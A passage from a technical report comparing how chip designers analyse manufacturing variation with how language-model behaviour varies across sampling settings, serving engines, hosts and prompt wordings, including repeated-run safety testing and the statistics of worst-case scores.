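| Finding which process properties matter most | Too inaccurate | Yes |

The first two rows differ because each new type of component multiplies the number of corners. Each Monte Carlo draw picks values for all the components at once, so the number of draws can stay the same.

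A bell curve has no end, so Monte Carlo sampling has no natural worst case. The slowest of 10,000 simulated chips will usually be slower than the slowest of 100, even though the design is the same. Designers therefore choose a yield first, say 99.9%, and report the delay that 99.9% of chips will meet. The worst result an AI evaluator finds over random conditions also tends to get worse as the number of conditions grows.

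Corners are more convenient while a design is changing because each corner is a fixed point, so a designer can change a transistor and rerun exactly the case that failed. *Simulation-Efficient Analog Circuit Yield Optimization via Monte Carlo Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that Monte Carlo sampling evaluates one candidate design but gives little guidance on how to improve it. A designer who learns that 4% of chips fail still has to look for a pattern in the draws that failed. Weber and Duarte recommend using statistical methods to judge the circuit, and corners to try out improvements and as a small double-check.

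Designers can also combine the two methods by fixing voltage and temperature at their extremes and drawing only the process variation at random. Some design kits let them fix part of the process too. The scripts in foss-eda-tools (2021), a collection of open-source chip-design software, switch random mismatch on or off independently of the process corner, so a designer can put every transistor at its slow setting and then add mismatch. *Breaking the Tuning Barrier* (2026) estimates the yield of memory circuits separately at TT, SS, FF, FS and SF in this way. The draws have to be repeated for each combination of process, voltage and temperature, so 1,000 draws at each of 45 combinations require 45,000 simulations.

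### Extrapolating from a bell curve

Designers can avoid huge samples by assuming the results follow a bell curve. They simulate a few hundred chips, fit the curve, and work out how many standard deviations lie between the mean and the specification limit. If the mean delay is 1,000 picoseconds and the standard deviation is 50, a limit of 1,200 is 4 standard deviations (4 sigma) above the mean, and a bell curve puts about 32 chips in a million beyond it.

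The fit uses the size of every result as well as whether it passed, so it needs far fewer draws. For the circuit that is good to 3.15 sigma, Weber and Duarte estimate that it needs about 1,100 draws instead of 16,000. But 1,000 draws from a bell curve usually reach only a little beyond 3 sigma, so a prediction at 4 or 5 sigma depends on an assumed shape for the part of the distribution where the designer has no data.

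SemiWiki, a site that covers the chip industry, describes a case in which the bell-curve assumption failed. The chipmaker STMicroelectronics (ST) presented it with Siemens EDA, which sells software for this problem. The engineers looked at the voltage inside a storage circuit, where a lower value was worse. A bell curve fitted to 1,000 samples predicted 723 millivolts at 4.5 sigma, but the worst of 894,000 samples was 680 millivolts.

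The real distribution must have had a longer tail than the fitted one. The comparison is not exact, because the worst of 894,000 draws from a bell curve would typically lie at about 4.8 sigma, but this explains little of the gap. For the extra 0.3 sigma to account for all 43 millivolts, one sigma would have to be about 143 millivolts and the mean nearly 1.4 volts. A storage circuit that ST tested in the same project ran on about 0.8 volts.

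Such tails arise even when every transistor property follows a bell curve, because circuits do not simply add those properties up. *Two Fast Methods for Estimating the Minimum Standby Supply Voltage* (Wang, Singhee and colleagues, 2010) studies the lowest supply voltage at which a memory cell keeps its contents. A cell must be able to hold both a 0 and a 1, so its minimum voltage is the larger of the voltages needed to hold each. Mismatch that makes one value easier to hold makes the other harder, and taking the larger voltage each time produces a lopsided distribution with a long upper tail.

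Choosing another standard curve may not help. Wang and colleagues fitted six standard curves, including the bell curve, to a set of 5,000 samples, and each one overestimated or underestimated the tail. The gamma distribution fitted best and stayed close up to about 6 sigma for a cell in a 90-nanometre process, but it was inaccurate for a cell in a 45-nanometre process. A curve that fitted the bulk of the data well did not necessarily fit the tail well, even for the same type of circuit.

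### Importance sampling

With ordinary sampling, designers run nearly all their simulations on chips that pass. In importance sampling, they draw failure-prone chips more often than those chips would occur in manufacturing, then give each failure a smaller weight to correct for the oversampling.

Let q(x) be the new density from which the designer draws. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral leaves the failure rate unchanged:

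p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average of I(x) f(x)/q(x) over draws from q. The designer can therefore estimate p from N such draws as

p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of I(x) w(x), where w(x) = f(x)/q(x).

A passing chip adds 0 and a failing chip adds its weight w, which is small if the new density q makes that chip much more common than it really is. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives every failing chip some chance of appearing. The identity holds for any system whose inputs have known probabilities, and researchers also use it to estimate the probability of rare failures in language models.

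Take a circuit with one varying property, measured in sigmas, that fails when the property exceeds 4. The true failure rate is about 32 in a million, and estimating it to within a 10% standard error by ordinary sampling takes about 3.2 million draws. Now shift the centre of the bell curve from 0 to 4, so that half the draws fail. The weight works out as

w(x) = exp(8 − 4x).

A failure at x = 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one at x = 5 as 0.000006, because a value of 5 is much rarer in real chips. With these weights, about 450 draws give the same 10% standard error, which is 7,000 times fewer.

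In theory, the best density to sample from is q(x) = I(x) f(x)/p, which draws only failing chips, each in proportion to how common it really is. Every draw would then have a weight of exactly p, so one draw would give the answer. But constructing this density requires already knowing p, so practical methods look for a density that resembles it.

### A six-transistor memory cell

Dolecek and colleagues applied the method to a standard memory cell. The cell has two inverters connected in a ring, each holding the other's state, and two more transistors that connect the ring to the rest of the memory. Lowering the supply voltage saves power while the memory is idle, but if the voltage drops too far, mismatch between the transistors can flip the ring's state, and the cell loses its bit.

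In the simulations, the threshold voltages of the six transistors varied independently along bell curves, with a standard deviation of 36 millivolts for the two p-type transistors and 50 millivolts for the four n-type ones. A cell failed if its noise margin, the largest disturbance it could withstand, was zero or less.

The method has two stages. In the search stage, the designer tries random shifts of the six thresholds and notes which ones bring the cell to the edge of failure. Among these, the designer picks the shift with the smallest total size, after dividing each threshold's shift by its own standard deviation:

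size² = (s₁/σ₁)² + (s₂/σ₂)² + … + (s₆/σ₆)²

The density of independent bell curves falls as this distance grows, so the nearest failing point is the most likely one. In the estimation stage, the designer centres the six bell curves on that point, draws samples from them, and weights the failures as above.

At a supply of 400 millivolts, one search found a shift of size 4.78. It moved one n-type threshold up by 1.7 sigma and its counterpart on the other side of the cell down by 3.5 sigma. No process corner contains this combination, because a corner moves all n-type transistors the same way. A failure exactly at the new centre has a weight of about 11 in a million. Two other shifts, of sizes 4.80 and 4.83, divided the change differently among the six transistors but led to nearly the same failure rate, so the method did not need to find the single best point.

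The results at three supply voltages were as follows. The last column comes from the slides Dolecek and colleagues used to present the work:

| Supply | Ordinary estimate | Ordinary runs | Reweighted estimate | Reweighted runs (paper) | Reweighted runs (slides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 mV | 5.4 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 4.9 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 300 mV | 3.65 in 10,000 | 1.2 million | 4.4 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
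| 400 mV | 3.1 in a million | 40 million | 3.0 in a million | 10,000 | 4,000 |

At 400 millivolts the estimates differ by only 3%, well within the error of either. Forty million ordinary draws contain about 124 failures, which gives a standard error of 9%, and the reweighted runs stopped at a standard error of about 10%. The 20% gap at 300 millivolts could also be due to chance.

Dolecek and colleagues report a 10,000-fold saving in runs at 400 millivolts, but the run counts in their paper give 4,000-fold (40 million divided by 10,000). The 10,000-fold figure matches the slides, which list 2,000 runs for the search and 2,000 for the estimate, or 4,000 in total. The paper also mentions a 10,000-run search at this voltage, and it is unclear whether the 10,000 runs in its table include that search. If they do not, the total is 20,000 runs and the saving falls to about 2,000-fold.

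The reported times fit the slides better. Forty million runs in two months is nearly eight per second. At that speed, 4,000 runs take about nine minutes, close to the ten minutes on the slides, and 10,000 take 22 minutes. The paper reports only that the new method took under two hours. With any of these run counts, the new method needs thousands of times fewer runs.

Dolecek and colleagues also warn against reporting such results only in sigmas, which make large errors look small. They consider a memory of 500,000 cells that can tolerate three bad ones. At the estimated failure rate its yield is 93%, but underestimating the sigma figure by 5% would lower the predicted yield to 38%.

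### When the reweighted estimate goes wrong

The memory cell was a favourable case because it had only six variables and a random search could easily find its failure region. At 400 millivolts, about 3,300 of the 10,000 shifts in the search were usable candidates.

A circuit may have several separate failure regions, and a search may find only one. Owen's (2018) lecture *Monte Carlo* gives a simple example in which failure occurs when either of two independent variables exceeds 6. An automatic search moved its sampling towards one of the two regions and missed the other, so its estimate of the failure probability was about half the true value. The draws don't reveal the error because they hardly ever land in the missed region.

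Designers can deal with this if they know the ways a circuit can fail. In a second experiment, Dolecek and colleagues listed four ways the cell could fail (reading a 0, reading a 1, writing a 0 and writing a 1) and found a separate shift for each. This took 5,600 runs instead of 800,000, according to their slides.

Uneven weights can also make an estimate unreliable. Owen estimates the chance that a software project of ten tasks, which takes about 18 days on average, will take more than 70 days. Multiplying all ten task times by four made long projects common, but one draw out of 10,000 then carried 43% of the total weight, and the sample was worth only about five equally weighted draws. Lengthening only the four tasks that determined the finishing date, and increasing the sample to 200,000, gave a stable estimate of 32 in a million.

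Owen suggests taking some of the draws from the original distribution. If a tenth of them come from there, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents a single unusual draw from dominating the result. This does little to uncover a missed region, however, because those draws find rare failures no faster than ordinary sampling does.

The number of variables also affects Dolecek's method, although it does not affect ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. In *HOLMES*, Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the method on whole memory arrays with 108 to 1,152 variables. With up to 756 variables, its error was between 5% and 8%. With 864, the error was 24.5%, even though the estimate had stabilized and met the stopping rule. For 1,152 variables they report an error of 67.8%, but the two failure rates they list, 0.153% and 0.263%, differ by 42% of the larger. They attribute the errors to the search stage, where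 failing points are sparse among so many variables and the method settles around the wrong one.

The savings were much smaller too, falling from 37-fold at 108 variables to 2.5-fold at 1,152. One reason is that between 0.26% and 3.6% of these arrays failed, so ordinary sampling already needed fairly few samples. *OpenACM* (2026) reports savings of 10- to 18-fold on other small arrays. The thousands-fold figure applies to failure rates of a few in a million.

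Xing and colleagues' own method uses a pretrained machine-learning model to predict which untested points will fail. Its error stayed within 5.9% at every size. The comparison can't measure error much more finely than that, because the ordinary estimate at 1,152 variables is based on about 263 failures and has a standard error of about 6%. The method still assumes one dominant failure region.

### Statistical blockade

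Drawing random transistor values takes almost no computation compared with simulating the circuit, so in *Statistical blockade*, Singhee and Rutenbar (2007) draw from the true distribution as usual but simulate only the chips that look likely to be extreme. They report computational savings of 10- to 100-fold.

In the method Wang and colleagues describe, the designer simulates about 1,000 random chips and uses them to train a classifier, a program that predicts from the transistor values alone whether a chip will be among the worst. The designer then draws many more chips, discards those the classifier labels ordinary, and simulates the rest. To avoid discarding extreme chips by mistake, the classifier lets through roughly the worst 3% when the designer wants the worst 1%.

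For even rarer failures, Wang and colleagues repeat the process. They use the worst 1% of chips to train a stricter classifier for the worst 0.01%, then use those to train another for the worst 0.0001%. To find the 6-sigma point for a memory cell, they sampled a billion chips but simulated only 41,721, which took several hours on one computer.

They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the extreme results alone. According to a theorem in extreme value theory, the part of a distribution beyond a high threshold approaches this family of curves under broad conditions. The fitted curve is therefore a better basis for extrapolation than a bell curve fitted to mostly ordinary chips. It also gives the failure rate for any limit in the tail, whereas importance sampling usually needs a new run for each limit.

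The classifier can still miss a failure region. In the memory cell, chips that hold a 0 poorly and chips that hold a 1 poorly lie in opposite directions from the typical chip. One classifier may not separate both groups from the ordinary chips between them. Wang and colleagues train a classifier for each stored value and simulate any chip that either classifier flags. They could do this because they knew in advance that the cell had two ways to fail.

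## Sampling settings and serving: how one model varies between deployments

Two copies of a model's weights are identical, unlike two transistors, but they can still give different answers. The company that runs the model chooses the sampling settings, software and hardware, and each can change the output. These choices are the closest AI counterpart to manufacturing variation, so they are a good test of the second premise, that evaluators can measure the ranges or likelihoods of the conditions that vary in use.

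### Sampling temperature

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, z. The serving software divides the scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores and favours the leading token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% at a temperature of 1. Other temperatures change them as follows:

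| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% |

The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0, so the software picks the token with the highest score. Many operators also set top-p, which discards the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. At a temperature of 1, it would keep A and B and discard C.

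Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw, because computers round numbers as they add them.

A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result, and a model's scores come from very long sums.

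Something must also change the order from one run to the next. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute this to the many parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), whose scheduling can vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes that explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. The lab blames the number of requests that the server handles together:

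1. The server groups requests from different users into a batch, which is larger when the server is busy.
2. The software divides each sum among the GPU's cores in whatever way is fastest for that batch size.
3. A different division adds the numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the scores.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer follows from the new token.

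A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so a difference in text may not change the score.

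When the lab forced the software to add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. However, a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that these fixes work only within one GPU architecture and offers a method that gives identical results across several. Unlike chip designers, who can only reduce mismatch, AI operators can remove this source of variation if they accept slower serving.

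### Numerical precision

Rounding matters more when the computer keeps fewer digits. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores 7 binary digits after the leading digit. FP16, another 16-bit format, stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23.

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect with a grid much like a set of corners. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In one setup, a model's top two candidates for the next word were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model continued differently.

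The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on AIME'24, a 30-problem mathematics exam. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 setups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the share of heads in 30 fair coin tosses also has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so changing the setup in BF16 had about as much effect as drawing fresh random answers. On MATH500, a much larger set of problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

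Averaging over repeated runs also reduces the spread. At a temperature of 0.7, going from 16 to 64 runs per problem cut the same model's BF16 spread on AIME'24 from 1.7 points to 0.4. Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs and reporting error bars, or using FP32 when reporting a single run at temperature zero. FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs, so few companies would use it to serve customers.

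Some hosts quantize the model, meaning they compress its weights to 8 bits or fewer each. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's platform for comparing models, warns that some hosts may do this without saying so.

### Serving engines and their hidden defaults

An inference engine is the program that loads a model and generates its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 such engines. They ran five models on five popular engines and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, number format and GPU the same. They set the temperature to zero and removed the batch effect by processing one request at a time.

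On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. Most of this 16.6-point gap came from two Ollama defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, and it penalized the model for repeating words, which harms step-by-step mathematics. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so the effects probably overlap.

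Another engine, LMDeploy, also added the extra token. Removing it raised LMDeploy's score from 73.5% to 78.2%, which puts all the engines except Ollama within about 0.3 points of each other. Most of the headline figure therefore comes from two software faults that an operator can fix, and evaluators should fix them before a sweep instead of counting them as variation.

Smaller differences remained on other tests. Ollama uses prefix caching, which saves computing time by reusing earlier computations. On GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, turning it off raised the same model's score by 3.5 points, or seven questions. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimization that consistently raised or lowered scores. They did find one place where thread timing matters, because LMDeploy breaks exact ties between tokens according to which thread finishes first.

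Engines can also affect safety. The success rate of attempts to make the DeepSeek model break its safety rules varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. But the models ranked in the same order as with the reference program in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. All the models had 30 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even within one engine, changing only the component that computes attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) altered the output text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

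Pape and colleagues also found 9,018 conference papers that ran language models locally. Of the 2,257 that released no code, only 36% named the engine they used.

### Chat templates and hosting companies

A chat template is code that turns a conversation into the single string of text a model reads, with markers that show who is speaking. If the template and the serving engine are incompatible, the model receives a malformed prompt.

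vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case. vLLM is an open-source engine, and the model was Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and offer it to customers. An engineer sent it 4,000 requests, many of which should have led it to call a tool, such as a search function. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid calls, but vLLM produced only 218. There were three causes:

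- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text and never gave a proper reply.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a form that the template did not expect, and the template printed fragments of code into the prompt.
- The program that read the model's tool calls rejected some because of small differences in their labels.

Fixing the template problems raised the number of valid calls to 1,007, but another 318 were still invalid. In some of these, the model had called a tool the user had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with software that restricts which tokens the model can choose while it writes a call, so part of the model's apparent reliability came from the service.

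Moonshot runs the same 4,000-request test on other companies that host its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports two measures. Schema accuracy is the share of a host's tool calls that have a valid form. Trigger similarity measures how closely a host agrees with Moonshot's service about when to call a tool, on a scale where 100% is perfect agreement. These are some of the results from November 2025 for one version of K2:

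| Host or engine | Tool calls | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Nebius called tools about half as often as Moonshot. Even if every Nebius call had matched a Moonshot call, the similarity could not have exceeded 67%.

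Schema accuracy fell into two clusters, with nine of the 16 services and engines in the full table scoring above 96% and six scoring between 72% and 76%. The lower cluster included the plain versions of vLLM and SGLang, so the lack of a safeguard like Moonshot's may explain most of the low scores. A bell curve fitted to these results would peak between the clusters, where only one of the 16 scored.

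A host's score on one model is also a poor predictor of its score on another. DeepInfra scored 100% on this version of K2 but 87% on K2 Thinking, while AtlasCloud scored 72% and 96%.

Moonshot set its pass mark by repeating the test on its own service, where the runs agreed by 84% on average and 82.7% at worst. It accepted any host above 80%. This is a sensible way to set a specification, because it allows for variation in the reference itself. But Moonshot competes with these hosts, and it chose both the test and the limit. It has published the testing program and half of the test requests, so others can check the results.

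Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many odd scores to users choosing the wrong sampling settings. The company's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when K2 reasons before answering. The company also found widespread differences between its own service and other companies', and expanded its test to include long mathematical answers and images.

Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, also describes a test of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that found surprising differences between hosts. The testers averaged 32 runs of a mathematics exam for each host, so chance is unlikely to explain large gaps. *DiFR* (2025) compared the output of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference setup and found that some matched it much more closely than others. A poor match does not prove that a host's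 version is worse, because it could come from heavy quantization or from a harmless difference in the chat template.

Users may not know which host answered them. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie studied OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several hosts. They conclude that open weights and a temperature of zero are not enough to make results reproducible there.

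Closed models also vary between deployments. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a gap between scores from the programming interfaces that evaluators normally test and scores from the chatbots that most people use. Differences between accounts did not seem to cause the gap. Three accounts with the same chatbot got similar scores, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for one Gemini model and 1.8 for a ChatGPT model.

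### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Most safety benchmarks run each prompt only a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) instead runs the same prompt many times at several temperatures and counts the unsafe or incoherent responses. It borrows the idea from electronics engineers, who stress a product to make its weaknesses appear sooner.

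If a prompt fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the number of failures K in N runs follows a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. The estimate of p is K/N, and over Q requests an operator can expect about Q × p failures.

Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from a safety benchmark called AIR-BENCH, five from each of 18 categories of risk. Each prompt ran 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model labelled every response. For comparison, Broadwater also scored the models in the usual way, with three runs per prompt at temperature 0. Two of the models looked almost equally safe on the usual score but had very different failure rates:

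| At temperature 0 | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style score (3 runs) | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Failure rate (100 runs) | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| No explicit refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Gibberish | 0% | 6.1% |

On these figures, Gemma would fail about 19,500 times in 100,000 requests and GPT-OSS about 7,800 times, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio depends on what counts as a failure. It is 4.3 for harmful responses alone and 11.4 if missing refusals count but gibberish does not.

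Running more samples cannot explain the difference from the benchmark scores, because the average of three runs and the average of 100 estimate the same quantity. The scoring rules give 1 point for a safe response, half a point for a missing refusal and nothing for the rest. Applying them to the 100-run results gives Gemma 0.805 + 0.141/2 ≈ 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. These are well below their benchmark scores of 0.978 and 0.989, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a companion paper, used just three runs per prompt and still found that three models failed in 7% to 11% of runs and the fourth in 31.9%.

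Failure rates did not generally rise with temperature. In a preliminary test of Gemma, the rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. In the main comparison, the rates for three models stayed roughly level between 0 and 0.8, and the rate for GPT-OSS fell from about 8% to 3%. Most of GPT-OSS's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish. Pape and colleagues note that always choosing the top token can trap some reasoning models in repetition, so a little randomness may have helped. An evaluator who tested only the highest temperature as the worst case would have missed GPT-OSS's worst result, just as a chip designer who tests only the hot corner can miss a failure that occurs when the chip is cold.

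### Are repeated runs independent?

Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation. The companion paper has enough data for a rough check. If every prompt had the same 31.9% chance of failing on each run, the share with no failures in three runs would be

(1 − 0.319)³ ≈ 32%.

If instead some prompts always failed and the rest never did, 68% of prompts would have had no failures. The actual share was about two-thirds. Across all four models, 14.4% of runs failed, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. That share would have been 63% if every pair had the same failure rate, and 86% if each pair either always or never failed. Failures were therefore heavily concentrated in particular prompts.

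The binomial model allows each prompt to have its own failure rate, so this clustering does not contradict it. But 9,000 responses to 90 prompts contain much less information than 9,000 responses to different prompts. Treating the responses as independent gives Gemma's 19.5% failure rate a standard error of 0.4 points. If each prompt either always or never fails, the standard error is 4.2 points. By the same reasoning, the gap between Gemma and GPT-OSS falls from about 23 standard errors to a little over two. Broadwater avoids this mistake in the temperature comparison by calculating the uncertainty across prompts.

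At temperature zero, runs differ only because of the server. On a server with the fix from Thinking Machines Lab, 100 runs would all give the same answer. By the rule of three, 100 independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3%, but 100 identical runs are no better evidence than one. On an ordinary server, the number of effectively independent runs is somewhere between 1 and 100, depending on how much the server's load varies.

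### What evaluators know about each condition

The conditions in this section fall into three groups:

| What is known | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Settings that an operator fixes | Temperature, top-p, repetition penalty, engine and version, number format, chat template, type and number of GPUs |
| Quantities that an operator can log | Batch size, which host answered, response time, answer length, invalid tool calls |
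| Quantities with little or no public data | How often each setting occurs in real use, which settings occur together, how many hosts alter the weights |

Each fixed setting has a known range or list of options, so evaluators can build a set of corners from them, as Yuan and colleagues in effect did. But the corners would not bound every result between them, because engines have no natural order, and although temperature does, raising it can either increase or decrease the failure rate.

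Monte Carlo sampling also needs likelihoods, and usage logs are the obvious source for them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) analysed requests to open-weight models that passed through the Chinese service AI Ping in late 2025. Of the 29 hosts on the service, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Prices were mostly close to the official ones, but speed and maximum input length varied widely. Customers also kept using old versions after new ones came out, so testing only the latest version would miss part of real use.

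These logs cover much less than a foundry's measurements do. Li and colleagues list fields that include the model, host, timing, length and sometimes the type of task, but not the sampling temperature or number format. They warn that a model's name does not prove that a host is using the original weights. Some hosts also returned empty responses with a success code, so a simple error count would be too low. The data come from one company's customers, and several of the researchers are on that company's team.

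Moonshot's table of hosts is the nearest thing to a foundry's statistical model, because it measures real deployments against a reference. What it lacks is each host's share of the traffic. If w_h is that share and p_h is the host's failure rate, the overall failure rate is

p = Σ_h w_h p_h.

Suppose some hosts produce valid tool calls 99% of the time and others 73% of the time, roughly like the two clusters in Moonshot's results. If the weaker hosts handle 10% of requests, 96% of all calls are valid. If they handle half, 86% are. The overall rate depends on the traffic shares as much as on the test results, and the shares would have to come from logs like AI Ping's.

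A developer that serves its own closed model is better placed to model this variation. It can record the temperature, batch size, hardware and software version together for every request, then test a random sample of those combinations. It would have to update the figures often. Li and colleagues found that several models responded faster at the end of their three-month study than in the first week after a host listed them, probably because hosts kept adjusting their systems.

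## Worst-case results when prompts are reworded or reformatted

Users choose the wording of their requests, unlike the model's temperature and serving software, which operators choose. An evaluator can test only a few of the possible wordings, so a wording sweep depends heavily on the third premise, that behaviour at tested points is evidence of behaviour at untested ones.

### Three scores from one sweep

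A perturbation is a small change to a prompt that should leave the correct behaviour unchanged. "What is 15% of 80?" still has the answer 12 after a typo, an extra space or a rewording such as "Find 15 percent of 80". Changing the 80 to 90 is not a perturbation, because the correct answer becomes 13.5.

Suppose an evaluator tries J wordings of each of N questions. Let Y_ij be 1 if the model answers question i correctly under wording j, and 0 if it doesn't. The same results then give three scores:

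- Average: (1/NJ) Σ_i Σ_j Y_ij
- Worst single wording: min_j (1/N) Σ_i Y_ij
- Per-question worst case: (1/N) Σ_i min_j Y_ij

The second score finds the wording with the lowest accuracy over all the questions. The third counts a question only if the model gets it right under every wording. A small invented example shows how far apart they can be:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Right under all three? |
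|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
| Question 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| Question 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| Question 4 | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| Score | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The average score and the score on the worst single wording are both 75%, but the per-question worst-case score is 25%. A company that puts every request into one template needs the score on the worst single wording, because it might have picked that template. The per-question worst case is more useful when every question matters and nobody controls the phrasing.

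### How chance lowers a worst score

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 wordings, each on 100 independently drawn questions, and the model's true accuracy is 80% under all of them. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. The lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest score will be near

80 − 1.87 × 4 ≈ 72.5%.

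The wording has no effect in this example, yet the sweep appears to show a drop of 7.5 points. If the specification required 75%, at least one wording would score below that about 84% of the time.

With 1,000 questions per wording, the lowest score would be near 77.6%. The evaluator can also retest the worst wording on fresh questions. If chance produced the drop, the score will return to about 80%. Using the same questions for every wording helps because an unusually hard sample then lowers all 20 scores together.

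Chance affects the per-question worst case even more. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, whatever the wording, it will get through 20 draws without a mistake only

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

of the time. A model like this on every question would have an average of 95% and a per-question worst case of 36%. It would also score 36% if the evaluator ran the original wording 20 times. A fair test therefore compares the worst of 20 wordings with the worst of 20 repeats.

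### Separating wording from noise

An evaluator who runs each wording several times on the same questions can estimate how much of the spread comes from the wording. If each wording's score is an average of R runs, then

observed variance between wordings = true wording variance + run variance/R.

Suppose scores from single runs of different wordings have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores from repeated runs of one wording have a standard deviation of 4. The variance due to wording is 25 − 16 = 9, so wording accounts for a standard deviation of 3 points. An evaluator who ran each wording only once would have attributed all 5 points to wording.

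A model's answers to the same prompt often vary enough to matter. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that this noise accounted for between 10% and 34% of the variance in outputs.

As in Broadwater's safety tests, repeated runs don't make up for too few questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyses 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Treating the attempts as independent made the error bars about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

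Two studies measured this noise and got different results. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared scores on matched items and found that they typically varied by 16, 10 and 19 percentage points between prompt templates, about 58, 11 and 16 times as much as when the same prompts were rerun. The ratio of 58 is so high partly because reruns in that case varied by only about 0.3 points. Average accuracy hardly changed between templates, as in the four-question example above.

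*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether paraphrasing a prompt changes which of several concerns a model deals with first, and found no reliable shift in any of four models. It used 262 prompts with one paraphrase of each, ran each paraphrase four times, and accounted for the prompts coming from only 34 families of similar scenarios. But one paraphrase per prompt can reveal only an average shift, so the worst case could still be much lower.

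### Brittlebench

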